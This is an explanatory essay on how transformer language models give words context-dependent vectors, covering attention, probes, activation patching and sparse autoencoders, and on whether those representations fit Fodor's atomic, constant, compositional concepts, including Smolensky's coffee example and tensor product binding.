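# Context dependence of word representations in language models and the atomicity of learned concepts

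## How a language model represents a word

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible continuation. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that changes with the sentence the word appears in. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank" but ends with a different one in each. An influential account of human thought instead describes a concept as a single fixed symbol that makes the same contribution to every thought it occurs in and combines with other symbols by rule.

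How well the representations that language models learn fit that account depends on three claims: that a word or concept has the same representation in every context (constancy), that the representation has no meaningful parts (indivisibility), and that general rules build complex representations from parts that can be recombined (systematic combination). Evidence for one claim need not support the others. Most of the evidence comes from measurements inside models, which are hard to understand without knowing roughly how a model processes a word.

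### One word through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. "Bank" is a single token in many models. A rarer word may take two or three, and researchers then have to decide how to represent the word with one vector. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) uses the vector of the word's last token, while *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) averages the vectors of all its tokens.

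Every token in the model's vocabulary has one row in a table of numbers called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's static embedding, and it is the same in every context. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base a measuring tool on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. Their example is the word "current" in "electric current", "current account" and "ocean current". At the embedding layer, all three occurrences have the same vector, apart from an adjustment for position, so any separation between them in later layers must come from the surrounding words.

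Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, proposes reading a word's static embedding as its prototypical meaning, which the layers then merge with the meanings of neighbouring words. This proposal fits "bank" poorly, since a word with two unrelated meanings has no single typical one, and its static embedding is probably closer to a blend of the two. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) makes the narrower point that a procedure that produces context-dependent vectors needs invariant ones as its input, which is harder to dispute.

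From the table the vector goes through a stack of layers, 12 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 64 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

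where $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$. Its value at a given layer is the token's contextual vector at that layer.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one attention head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W$$

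Here $x_j$ is the running vector at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix the model learned in training, and the weights $a_{i,j}$, which the head computes from the vectors, add up to 1. If a head at "bank" in "the river bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.7, it adds mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "river" to the running vector at "bank". A layer has many heads, each with its own matrices. The feed-forward network, which supplies the second addition, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original vector size. The numbers just after the non-linear function are the network's neurons.

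Because layers add to the running vector instead of overwriting it, the static embedding of "bank" remains, in most current designs, a term in the sum that makes up every contextual vector of "bank". Later layers may not still use that term, since other additions may cancel or outweigh it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the running vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices so that the token that actually comes next receives a high probability. The final vector at "bank" is therefore used to predict whatever follows "bank", and it may not cleanly represent what "bank" means.

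### Left-to-right and bidirectional models

The sum in the attention formula runs only over positions up to and including $i$. GPT-2, Qwen and Meta's Llama work this way, so a word's vector can reflect only the word itself and what comes before it. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and its attention includes the words on both sides.

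In a left-to-right model, a word's vector cannot depend on the words that come after it. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) compares "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". In such a model, the vectors for "She loves summer" are identical in the two sentences at every layer. Likewise, GPT-2 gives "bank" the same vector in "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was robbed", whereas BERT can give it two different vectors because it also uses the words that follow.

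Feng and colleagues measured the consequence with five-word sentences. They tried to predict a property of one word from the vector of another, such as whether the subject noun denotes something animate. This worked from any position with BERT, but largely failed with a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model when the vector came from a word before the noun. Further training with two-sided attention brought Llama's pattern closer to BERT's, though it weakened the model's use of earlier words. Springer and colleagues found a simpler remedy: give the model the text twice and take the vectors from the second copy, where the model can use every word of the first.

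Word order matters in experiments on ambiguous words because a left-to-right model computes the vector at each word from only that word and the ones before it. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied three such models. One of their sentence pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Before "bank", the model has seen only "The" in the first sentence and "I need to go to the" in the second. The two vectors at "bank" will differ, but neither "river" nor "deposit" can have contributed to the difference. Another pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the vectors there are identical too, and any effect must arise at a later token. This problem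 does not occur in pairs where the cue comes first, such as "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall".

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1. Some studies, including Scott and colleagues', report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine.

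In a model whose vectors have only two entries, "bank" might be (2, 1) in a river sentence and (2, −1) in a savings sentence. The dot product of these vectors is 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3 and both have length √5, so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. If the shared first entry were 4 instead of 2, the cosine would rise to 15/17, or about 0.88, even though the second entries would still differ by 2. A high cosine therefore does not show that a model has stopped distinguishing two senses.

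In real models, vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. A raw cosine therefore means little unless it is compared with the cosines between randomly chosen words in the same layer.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on a model's vectors. To test for the sense of "bank", the researcher collects its vectors from many sentences, labels each "river" or "money", trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information can be read from the vectors, but not that the model uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues stress. A powerful probe may also learn the task on its own instead of finding the answer in the vectors, so Feng and colleagues repeated their tests with random labels.

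Ablation removes part of a network and measures how much the predictions get worse. For example, a researcher can set a group of neurons to zero, or to their average over many texts. Ait Hou and Hwa used averages to replace the neurons that responded selectively to the financial sense of "bank". The model became worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions but no worse at predicting sentences about river banks. Such results show that the predictions depend on the removed part, which no probe can show. They need careful interpretation, because setting neurons to zero can push the network into states that never arise in normal use, and other components sometimes compensate for the removed part, which hides its importance.

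In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two texts, copies a vector from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and position, and runs the remaining layers. If the prediction for the second text shifts towards that for the first, for instance from "Italy" to "France", the copied vector carried enough information to cause the shift. Patching does not show what form that information takes in the vector, because the rest of the network processes the vector through non-linear steps. Scott and colleagues therefore note that a successful patch does not show whether a linear probe could have read the word's sense at that layer.

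### Features as directions

A vector with thousands of entries is hard to interpret entry by entry, because most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Much recent work starts instead from the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues with making the term popular, in the form "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". A feature here is a property of the input, such as being about tennis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as

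$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's vector for the input $x$, $a_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength with which the feature is present. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would have positive strengths for tennis, for each player, for England and for a decisive victory, and a strength of zero for nearly everything else.

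Early evidence for the hypothesis came from static embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to "Paris". The hypothesis is used frequently, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports no consensus on how to formulate it correctly. It can mean that each feature has its own one-dimensional direction or, more strictly, that features add up and scale as linear algebra requires. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the claim that all features are linear directions as "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that directions approximate some features well.

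If features are directions, models seem to need far more of them than their vectors have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and $d$ is typically in the thousands. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Overlap does not necessarily prevent a feature from being recovered. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy" directions that are not perpendicular. A probe can recover "cat" perfectly if the probe's own direction is perpendicular to "happy".

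When there are more features than dimensions, this no longer works for all of them at once, and recovery depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present in any one input. In the two-entry model, for example, let (1, 0) be the direction for the word "bank", (0, 1) the direction for rivers and (0, −1) the direction for money. The river sentence is then 2×(1, 0) + 1×(0, 1) = (2, 1), and the savings sentence is (2, −1). All three features can be recovered from two dimensions as long as rivers and money don't occur in the same sentence. In a sentence about a savings bank beside a river, the river and money features cancel, which leaves (2, 0), the same vector as for a sentence with neither.

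### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from a model's vectors. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) keeps the word "feature" for a concept the model really operates on and calls a direction that the autoencoder has learned a "latent", a useful distinction, since a latent may or may not match a feature. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe, an encoder computes an activation strength for each latent,

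$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, which favours descriptions that use few latents, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

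In the toy model, the autoencoder has three latents with the directions above. Each row of $W_e$ equals the matching direction, $b_d$ is zero, and every entry of $b_e$ is −0.1. For the river sentence, (2, 1), the encoder computes 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 for the first latent, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the second, and −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 for the third, which ReLU sets to 0.

| Latent | Direction | Activation, river sentence (2, 1) | Activation, savings sentence (2, −1) |
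|---|---|---|---|
| the word "bank" | (1, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| rivers | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0 |
| money | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.9 |

The decoder returns 1.9×(1, 0) + 0.9×(0, 1) = (1.9, 0.9). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the activation penalty is 0.01×2.8 = 0.028, so the total is 0.048. The reconstruction is slightly smaller than the original, as it tends to be in real SAEs of this type, because smaller activations lower the penalty.

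The "bank" latent has the same direction in both sentences of the table because an SAE's decoder directions are fixed once training ends, and only the activations depend on the input. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists a linear relation between concepts and vectors among the assumptions of most mainstream SAEs. The constant direction is therefore built into the method and is not evidence that the model has a constant symbol for "bank". An SAE can still show which latents respond to a word and whether the same ones respond in all its contexts. But if the contribution of "bank" did change direction with each context, the change could appear only as additional latents or a larger reconstruction error.

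## What it means for a concept to be atomic

The word "classical" refers to two different doctrines in the literature on concepts. The classical theory of concepts holds that the concept behind a single word is a definition made up of simpler concepts, so that BACHELOR is UNMARRIED plus MAN. (Capitals name concepts and quotation marks name words.) In a classical architecture, a mind or machine processes representations by manipulating symbols according to their structure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), the best-known defender of atomic concepts, accepted the classical architecture but rejected the classical theory of concepts.

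Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), set two conditions for a classical architecture. First, some of its symbols must be complex, meaning that they literally contain other symbols, and the content of a complex symbol must depend on the contents and arrangement of its parts. Second, the architecture's processes must respond to that structure. Their example is a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. Given A&B, it writes A, and the same rule works however long the expressions joined by "&" are. In the networks they were criticising, a unit labelled "A&B" could activate a unit labelled "A", but the first unit did not contain the second.

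These conditions don't determine which symbols are atomic. A mind could treat CUP as a basic symbol, or treat HAS-A-HANDLE as basic and use it to define CUP. Either mind could combine CUP with other symbols by rule, so Fodor could consistently reject definitions without giving up the architecture.

### Definitions, prototypes and holism

Definitions are appealing because they would explain several things about a concept at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that a person could learn BACHELOR by assembling its components and recognise a bachelor by checking each of them, and the concept would apply to exactly the people who satisfy them all. But convincing definitions are scarce. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963. They have since published dozens of papers without agreeing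 on a replacement.

Fodor and his colleagues also tested definitions experimentally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*. Their test sentence said that if nearly all the men in a room are bachelors, few of them have spouses. If "bachelor" contains a hidden "not married", the sentence should be as hard to understand as a version with "not married" in place of "bachelors", but people found the "bachelors" version easier.

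How much the experiment shows depends on what it means for a concept to have structure. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, distinguish two models. On the containment model, a concept cannot occur in thought unless its parts occur too, as DROPPED THE ACCORDION cannot occur without ACCORDION. On the inferential model, RED may involve COLOUR only in the sense that people who think something is red tend to infer that it is coloured. The experiment is evidence against the view that BACHELOR contains its definition, but much weaker evidence against the view that BACHELOR merely gives access to it.

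Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, replaces strict conditions with typical features. Something is a fruit if it has enough of the features that fruits tend to have. Unlike definitions, this explains why people judge apples to be more typical fruits than plums and are quicker to classify apples as fruit. It explains considered judgments less well. For example, most people, even children, would say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon was still a dog.

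Fodor's main objection was that prototypes do not combine. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is perhaps a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which neither prototype predicts. CHAIRS THAT WERE PURCHASED ON A WEDNESDAY seems to have no prototype. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, reply that richer structures combine better. An arctic bicycle typically has studded tyres, although these are not among the features of ARCTIC or BICYCLE. In experiments that Keil helped to run, changing the causal links between the features of two such concepts led to corresponding changes in the features of the combination. This supports the view that concepts have some explanatory structure, but gives little support to a theory that they are only lists of typical features.

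Holists go further and make a concept's content depend on all of the thinker's beliefs that involve it. They start from W. V. Quine's view that we test beliefs against evidence together rather than one by one. If so, there may be no principled line between the inferences that fix a word's meaning and those that reflect general knowledge, and a theorist who says that some inferences fix meaning has to say that they all do. Fodor objected that no two people would then share a concept, since almost everyone has some odd belief about almost everything. He also argued that a complex concept's inferences, like its prototype, cannot always be derived from its parts. Someone who thinks brown cows are dangerous infers DANGEROUS from BROWN COW, but neither BROWN nor COW supplies that inference.

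Keil and Wilson reply to the first objection by comparing beliefs to the solar system. Every mass in the solar system affects the orbit of every moon, yet a planet and its moons can be understood almost completely without considering the rest. Beliefs may form similar clusters, which would keep a concept fairly stable while beliefs elsewhere change. This reply works only if two people can share a concept to a degree, and Fodor thought they could not.

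### Fodor's atomism

Fodor held that most concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure and get their content from a relation to the world. Roughly, DOG means dog because dogs cause it to occur. A fox at dusk may cause it too, but only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause it even if foxes never did. Knowing that dogs bark helps to connect DOG with dogs, but that knowledge is not part of the concept, so people with very different beliefs can share it. Fodor pointed out that the philosopher George Berkeley believed chairs were mental and still had the concept CHAIR.

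Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review Essay*, quote the central claim of Fodor's 1998 book, that having one concept never requires having any other. Complex concepts must be an exception, since Fodor held that nobody can have THE MORNING STAR without MORNING. For simple concepts, the claim could mean that a mind might have DOG and no other concept. Times Higher Education's *Lessons in Mentalese*, a review of the book, calls that obviously false, because a concept must be able to combine with others to form a complete thought. The objection doesn't apply to a weaker reading, on which having DOG may require having some other concepts, but no particular one, not even ANIMAL.

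Keil and Wilson doubt that even RED, which looks like the best candidate for an atom, is atomic. They would hesitate to say that a creature has the concept RED if it could see red things but could not see or think about any other colour. They also observe that a thing with only plastic parts must be plastic, while a thing with only small parts need not be small. They trace this difference to the internal structures of PLASTIC and SMALL. An atomist can answer that people simply know these facts about plastic and size. This answer is consistent, but it implies that most of what psychologists study is knowledge associated with a concept rather than part of the concept itself.

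Some philosophers accept that division. Laurence and Margolis propose an atomic core with links to a prototype, a small theory and other structures, each with a different function. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, uses "concept" for the reusable mental representation and "conceptions" for the information that comes with it. Someone who plans to hunt birds and someone who plans to keep them as pets may both use BIRD while drawing on different conceptions. If this is right, atomism is compatible with typicality effects and with a good deal of variation between contexts.

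### Compositionality, productivity and systematicity

Fodor's objections to prototypes and to holism both assume that concepts combine by rule. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, gives the standard statement of this principle: what a complex expression means is a function of what its constituents mean and how they are put together, and of nothing else. Werning, in *Non-symbolic compositional representation and its neuronal foundation*, writes it as

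$$\mu(\sigma(t_1,\dots,t_n)) = m_\sigma(\mu(t_1),\dots,\mu(t_n))$$

Here $\mu$ gives the meaning of an expression, $\sigma$ is a rule of grammar that joins the expressions $t_1$ to $t_n$, and $m_\sigma$ is the matching operation on meanings. Suppose "brown" means the set of brown things and "cow" means the set of cows. If $\sigma$ puts an adjective before a noun, $m_\sigma$ can take the overlap of the two sets, so that "brown cow" means the set of things that are both brown and cows. The same operation works for "red square", and it explains why every brown cow is brown.

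The equation requires only that some operation $m_\sigma$ exists, so even a huge table listing the result for every combination would qualify. A transformer also satisfies it almost automatically if the static embeddings of its tokens count as the meanings of the parts, because the model computes its final vectors from those embeddings and their order.

The equation also doesn't require the whole to contain its parts. Werning proves this with a standard theory in which the meaning of a sentence is the set of situations that make it true. For any sentence S, "not not S" is true in the same situations as S, so the two have the same meaning. Suppose the meaning of a part were always part of the meaning of the whole. Then the meaning of S would be part of the meaning of "not S", and the meaning of "not S" would be part of the meaning of "not not S", which is the meaning of S. Two things that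 are parts of each other are identical, so S and "not S" would mean the same, which is absurd. A system can therefore combine meanings by rule without preserving them in the result.

Fodor and Pylyshyn needed more than the equation to explain two facts about people. The first is productivity, which means that there is no upper limit to the number of thoughts a person could in principle have. Anyone who can think that the dog is on the deck can also think that the dog that chased the squirrel is on the deck, or the dog that chased the squirrel that foraged for nuts. Since memory is finite, people must build these thoughts from a finite stock of parts.

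Systematicity means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Someone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by the parts that sentences share, and add that each word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression it occurs in. Idioms are the exception. "Kicked" and "bucket" do not have their usual meanings in "the man kicked the bucket", so knowing the idiom doesn't help with understanding "the man kicked over the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn also used systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of the mind.

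### Three separate claims

Fodor's position contains the three claims that evidence from language models can test. Constancy comes from the explanation of systematicity, since "girl" has to contribute the same thing on either side of "loves". Atomism adds indivisibility. Systematic combination comes from the classical architecture, and it is stronger than the equation because it requires general rules and reusable parts, which a table of results does not provide. Someone who thinks concepts are definitions can accept constancy and systematic combination but deny indivisibility, by holding that BACHELOR is UNMARRIED plus MAN in every thought.

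Each claim can also hold when the other two fail. The label "blackbird" means the same on every case in a museum, but it has meaningful parts, "black" and "bird". No general rule derives its meaning from those parts, since a crow is a black bird but not a blackbird, and the museum's labels do not combine into longer messages, so only constancy holds. A short blast on a car horn has no meaningful parts and does not combine with other signals. It may be a warning on one street and a greeting on the next, so only indivisibility holds. In Latin, "puer puellam amat" means "the boy loves the girl" and "puella puerum amat" means "the girl loves the boy". The word for "girl" changes its form and has a meaningful ending, but general rules build both sentences, so only the claim about combination holds.

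The Latin case also shows that constancy depends on whether one compares wholes or parts. The whole word changes from "puellam" to "puella", while the stem "puell-" stays the same. Likewise, the toy model's two vectors for "bank" differed but had the same first entry.

### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle, the physical item or pattern that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. In a language model, the vehicle is a vector or part of one. Different vehicles can carry the same content, as the spoken and written word "water" do. Stainton and Viger imagine a bilingual man, Juan, who thinks about the Roman orator Cicero under both an English and a Spanish name. "Cicero" and "Cicerón" have the same meaning, even for Juan, but he is more inclined to conclude that Latin philosophers were gifted when he uses the Spanish name. A single vehicle can also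 carry two unrelated contents, as the static embedding of "bank" does.

A word that has different vectors in two sentences may still have the same content in both. The principle that Fodor and Pylyshyn need for systematicity is about content, so different vectors could satisfy it. But Fodor also held that a concept's identity depends on its vehicle as well as on what it refers to, because otherwise he could not explain how someone can think about the morning star and the evening star without realising that they are the same planet.

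Two vectors need not be identical to be instances of the same symbol, just as a word remains the same word in a different typeface. Fodor and Pylyshyn require that the physical properties that encode a symbol's structure also cause the system's behaviour. This suggests counting two vectors as the same symbol if the rest of the model processes them alike wherever the concept matters. Cosine similarity can't show whether it does. Replacing one vector with the other and checking whether the model's predictions change is a better test, though not a conclusive one.

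### Hard cases for constant atoms

An atomist can explain a homonym like "bank" as two concepts that share a spelling, each of which can stay constant across contexts. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat "chicken" the same way, with one concept for the animal and one for the food. They argue that context selects one of these meanings rather than creating it. If "feed the" could make any word for a food refer to an animal, "feed the veal" would make sense.

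The animal and computer senses of "mouse" could also be two atoms, but their meanings are related. Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore later said of "lamb" that the two concepts themselves are unrelated. The relation lies in the fact that the meat comes from the animal, and in what people know about it. On that view, the two concepts of "mouse" have no more in common than the two concepts of "bank". But people extend such patterns on their own. A diner who sees emu on a menu for the first time knows that it is meat, without having been taught a second concept. This looks more like a general rule than a list of separate atoms.

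"Red" causes a different problem. "Brown cow" means the overlap of cows and brown things, but "red hair" does not simply mean the overlap of hair and red things, because red hair is closer to orange and red wine is closer to purple. An atomist could posit one RED for hair and another for wine, but with many such atoms, the meanings of "red" would start to resemble a phrase book, with a separate entry for each combination. A better option is to treat "red" as Fodor and Pylyshyn treat "good". A good book is good to read and a good rest is refreshing, yet "good" has a single meaning, roughly "answers to the relevant interest", which leaves the interest unspecified. People can understand "a good flurg" without knowing what a flurg is. "Red" might similarly mean "on the red side for things of its kind". Its contribution would then be constant, while the resulting colour would depend on the noun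 and on what people know about hair or wine.

It is hard to count the meanings of "open". People open doors, books, shops, wounds and bank accounts. "She opened the window and the box" sounds ordinary, while "she opened the window and a bank account" sounds like a joke. This suggests at least two senses, but many uses fall between these cases. Fodor held that "keep" expresses one concept in both "keep the money" and "keep the crowd happy", and that the apparent difference is only the difference between having money and the crowd's being happy. By the same reasoning, OPEN could be one concept.

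An atomist can explain any apparent change in a word's meaning either by positing another concept or by attributing the change to the surrounding words. If the atomist can choose between these explanations after seeing the results, any result is compatible with the claim that concepts stay constant across contexts. A fair test therefore requires deciding how many concepts a word expresses before looking at the vectors, on independent grounds such as whether two uses can share a verb.

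### Two kinds of atom

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders and similar methods also call the basic directions in a learned dictionary "atoms". These directions are basic because the dictionary rebuilds vectors from them, whereas Fodor's atoms are basic because no part of them has a meaning of its own. A direction can be an atom in one sense but not the other.

In the toy model, an autoencoder that rebuilds the river sentence, (2, 1), exactly from the "bank" direction (1, 0) and the river direction (0, 1) needs activations of 2 and 1, a total of 3. A single direction of length 1 that points the same way as (2, 1) needs an activation of only √5, or about 2.24. Since training penalises total activation, an autoencoder with spare latents can reduce this penalty by giving "river bank" its own direction. That direction would be an atom of the dictionary, even though Fodor counts RIVER BANK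 as a complex concept with two parts.

A concept can be atomic in Fodor's sense even if its representation is spread over many neurons or directions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that distributing a representation like this "in no way implies constituent structure", because constituents must have contents of their own. So the thousands of entries in a vector are not evidence that the concept it represents has parts. Latents with recognisable meanings are a bigger problem for atomism. If a model built CUP out of features such as HAS-A-HANDLE wherever the concept occurred, that would count against Fodor's atomism, though not against a classical architecture, which allows concepts to have definitions.

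But a latent for handles that is active whenever a language model reads "cup" could also reflect knowledge about cups that accompanies the concept, like Shea's conceptions. On the containment model, a concept cannot occur without its parts, so a researcher could test whether HAS-A-HANDLE is a part by removing the latent's contribution. If the language model still treats the word as meaning a cup, HAS-A-HANDLE was not a part of the concept in this sense.

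## Smolensky's coffee example and the dispute over context-dependent constituents

In the 1980s a group of researchers, the connectionists, tried to explain thought with networks of simple connected units, the forerunners of today's language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that these networks either fail to explain systematicity, the fact that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have certain others, or add nothing to the classical account. Their argument has four steps:

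1. Human thought is systematic, and not by accident.
2. Classical constituents explain why. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same symbols, and the same rules build both.
3. A network without classical constituents gives no reason to expect systematicity.
4. A network with classical constituents merely implements a classical system, as a chip runs a program, and is not a rival theory of thought.

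Systematicity extends to inference. Lormand (1991) points out in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* that nobody can infer P&Q from P&Q&R without also being able to infer P from P&Q. Lormand also explains why evolution alone cannot account for such facts about people. An insect-like creature might have only four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Each thought could have its own inborn unit, and natural selection could explain why every such creature has all four. But people have too many thoughts, and their thoughts differ too much from person to person, for evolution to have supplied them one at a time.

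Fodor and Pylyshyn used small examples, in which one unit stands for one thing, to argue that networks without classical constituents fail. If a unit stands for the whole thought that Mary loves John, nothing guarantees that the network also has a unit for the thought that John loves Mary. If each word has a unit instead, both thoughts activate the same three units, so the network represents them identically. They then asserted in a single sentence that nothing relevant changes if a pattern over many units replaces each unit.

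Critics attacked that sentence. Lormand accepts it when two thoughts are patterns over separate groups of units. But if they are different patterns over the same units, a network that can have one thought already has all the units it needs for the other. It still needs connections that can produce both patterns, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think such connections are impossible.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1993) found the same gap in another way. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, he points out that a connectionist network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which can combine symbols by rule. An argument that no network can do this must therefore contain a mistake. A defender could restrict the argument to systems without classical constituents, but Chalmers replies that the argument would then assume what it was supposed to prove.

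### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that patterns over many units do have constituents, but that these constituents change with context. His example in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) started from a suggestion Pylyshyn made in a 1984 debate, that a network's representation of coffee is its representation of a cup with coffee minus its representation of a cup without coffee.

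Smolensky imagined a network whose units stand for features. A cup with coffee activates units for brown liquid with a flat top, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, a burnt smell, and an upright container with a handle. An empty cup activates only the last unit, so subtracting its features from those of the cup with coffee leaves the other five. One could equally start with a can, a tree or a man with coffee. Smolensky's 1988 paper lists features only for the cup, and the other examples follow Lormand's account of a later version.

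| Start with | Subtract | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| cup with coffee | cup without coffee | hot brown liquid with a flat top, curved sides and a burnt smell, touching porcelain |
| can with coffee | can without coffee | burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder |
| tree with coffee | tree without coffee | brown beans hanging in mid-air |
| man with coffee | man without coffee | a cup with coffee |

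Smolensky concluded that a network has no single representation of coffee, only a family of patterns that resemble one another. The cup remainder has five features and the can remainder has two (a burnt smell and granules in a cylinder), and they share only the smell. If each active feature has the value 1, their cosine similarity is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The tree remainder shares no features with either unless "brown" counts as a separate feature. Smolensky called the features crude and expected real networks to use finer ones, which might overlap more.

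Subtracting the empty cup also fails to isolate coffee cleanly. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" is a feature of the coffee and cup together, and it remains after the subtraction only because an empty cup lacks it. Smolensky accepted this and held that a network's patterns divide into constituents only approximately.

According to Smolensky, classical systems and networks differ in where a symbol's context is found. In a classical system, the context is "manifest around it" and consists of other symbols. The word "coffee" has the same letters in "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", and only its neighbours differ. In a network, the context is "manifest inside it", so the pattern for coffee in a cup includes contact with porcelain. The features that the coffee patterns share lead the network to process them in similar ways, and Smolensky thought that this approximate sameness could serve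 nearly the same function as the exact sameness of a classical symbol.

In Smolensky's account, the representation of coffee changes with context and has meaningful parts, so it is neither constant nor indivisible. Systematic combination holds only approximately. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already replied to the point about features, noting that classical theories of speech sounds, vision and word meaning also break representations into features. Smolensky therefore differs from them in claiming that the constituents change with context.

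### Tensor products

The coffee example doesn't say how a context changes a constituent. Smolensky later supplied a rule, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved one. Every filler has a vector $f_i$ and every role a vector $r_i$. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each entry of one vector by each entry of the other, an operation written $\otimes$. It then adds the bindings together:

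$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

In a simplified example without the verb, John is (1, 2), Mary is (2, −1), the lover role is (1, 1) and the loved role is (1, −1). Binding each person's vector to its role before adding preserves the information about who is the lover and who is loved. Adding the vectors for John and Mary without roles loses it, because the sum is (3, 1) whoever loves whom.

| Sentence | Lover binding | Loved binding | Sum |
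|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (2, −2, −1, 1) | (3, −1, 1, 3) |
| Mary loves John | (2, 2, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (3, 1, 1, −3) |

We can find the lover in the first sentence by splitting the sum into the pairs (3, −1) and (1, 3) and taking the dot product of each pair with the lover role, (1, 1). The results are 2 and 4. Dividing them by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with the loved role give (2, −1), the vector for Mary.

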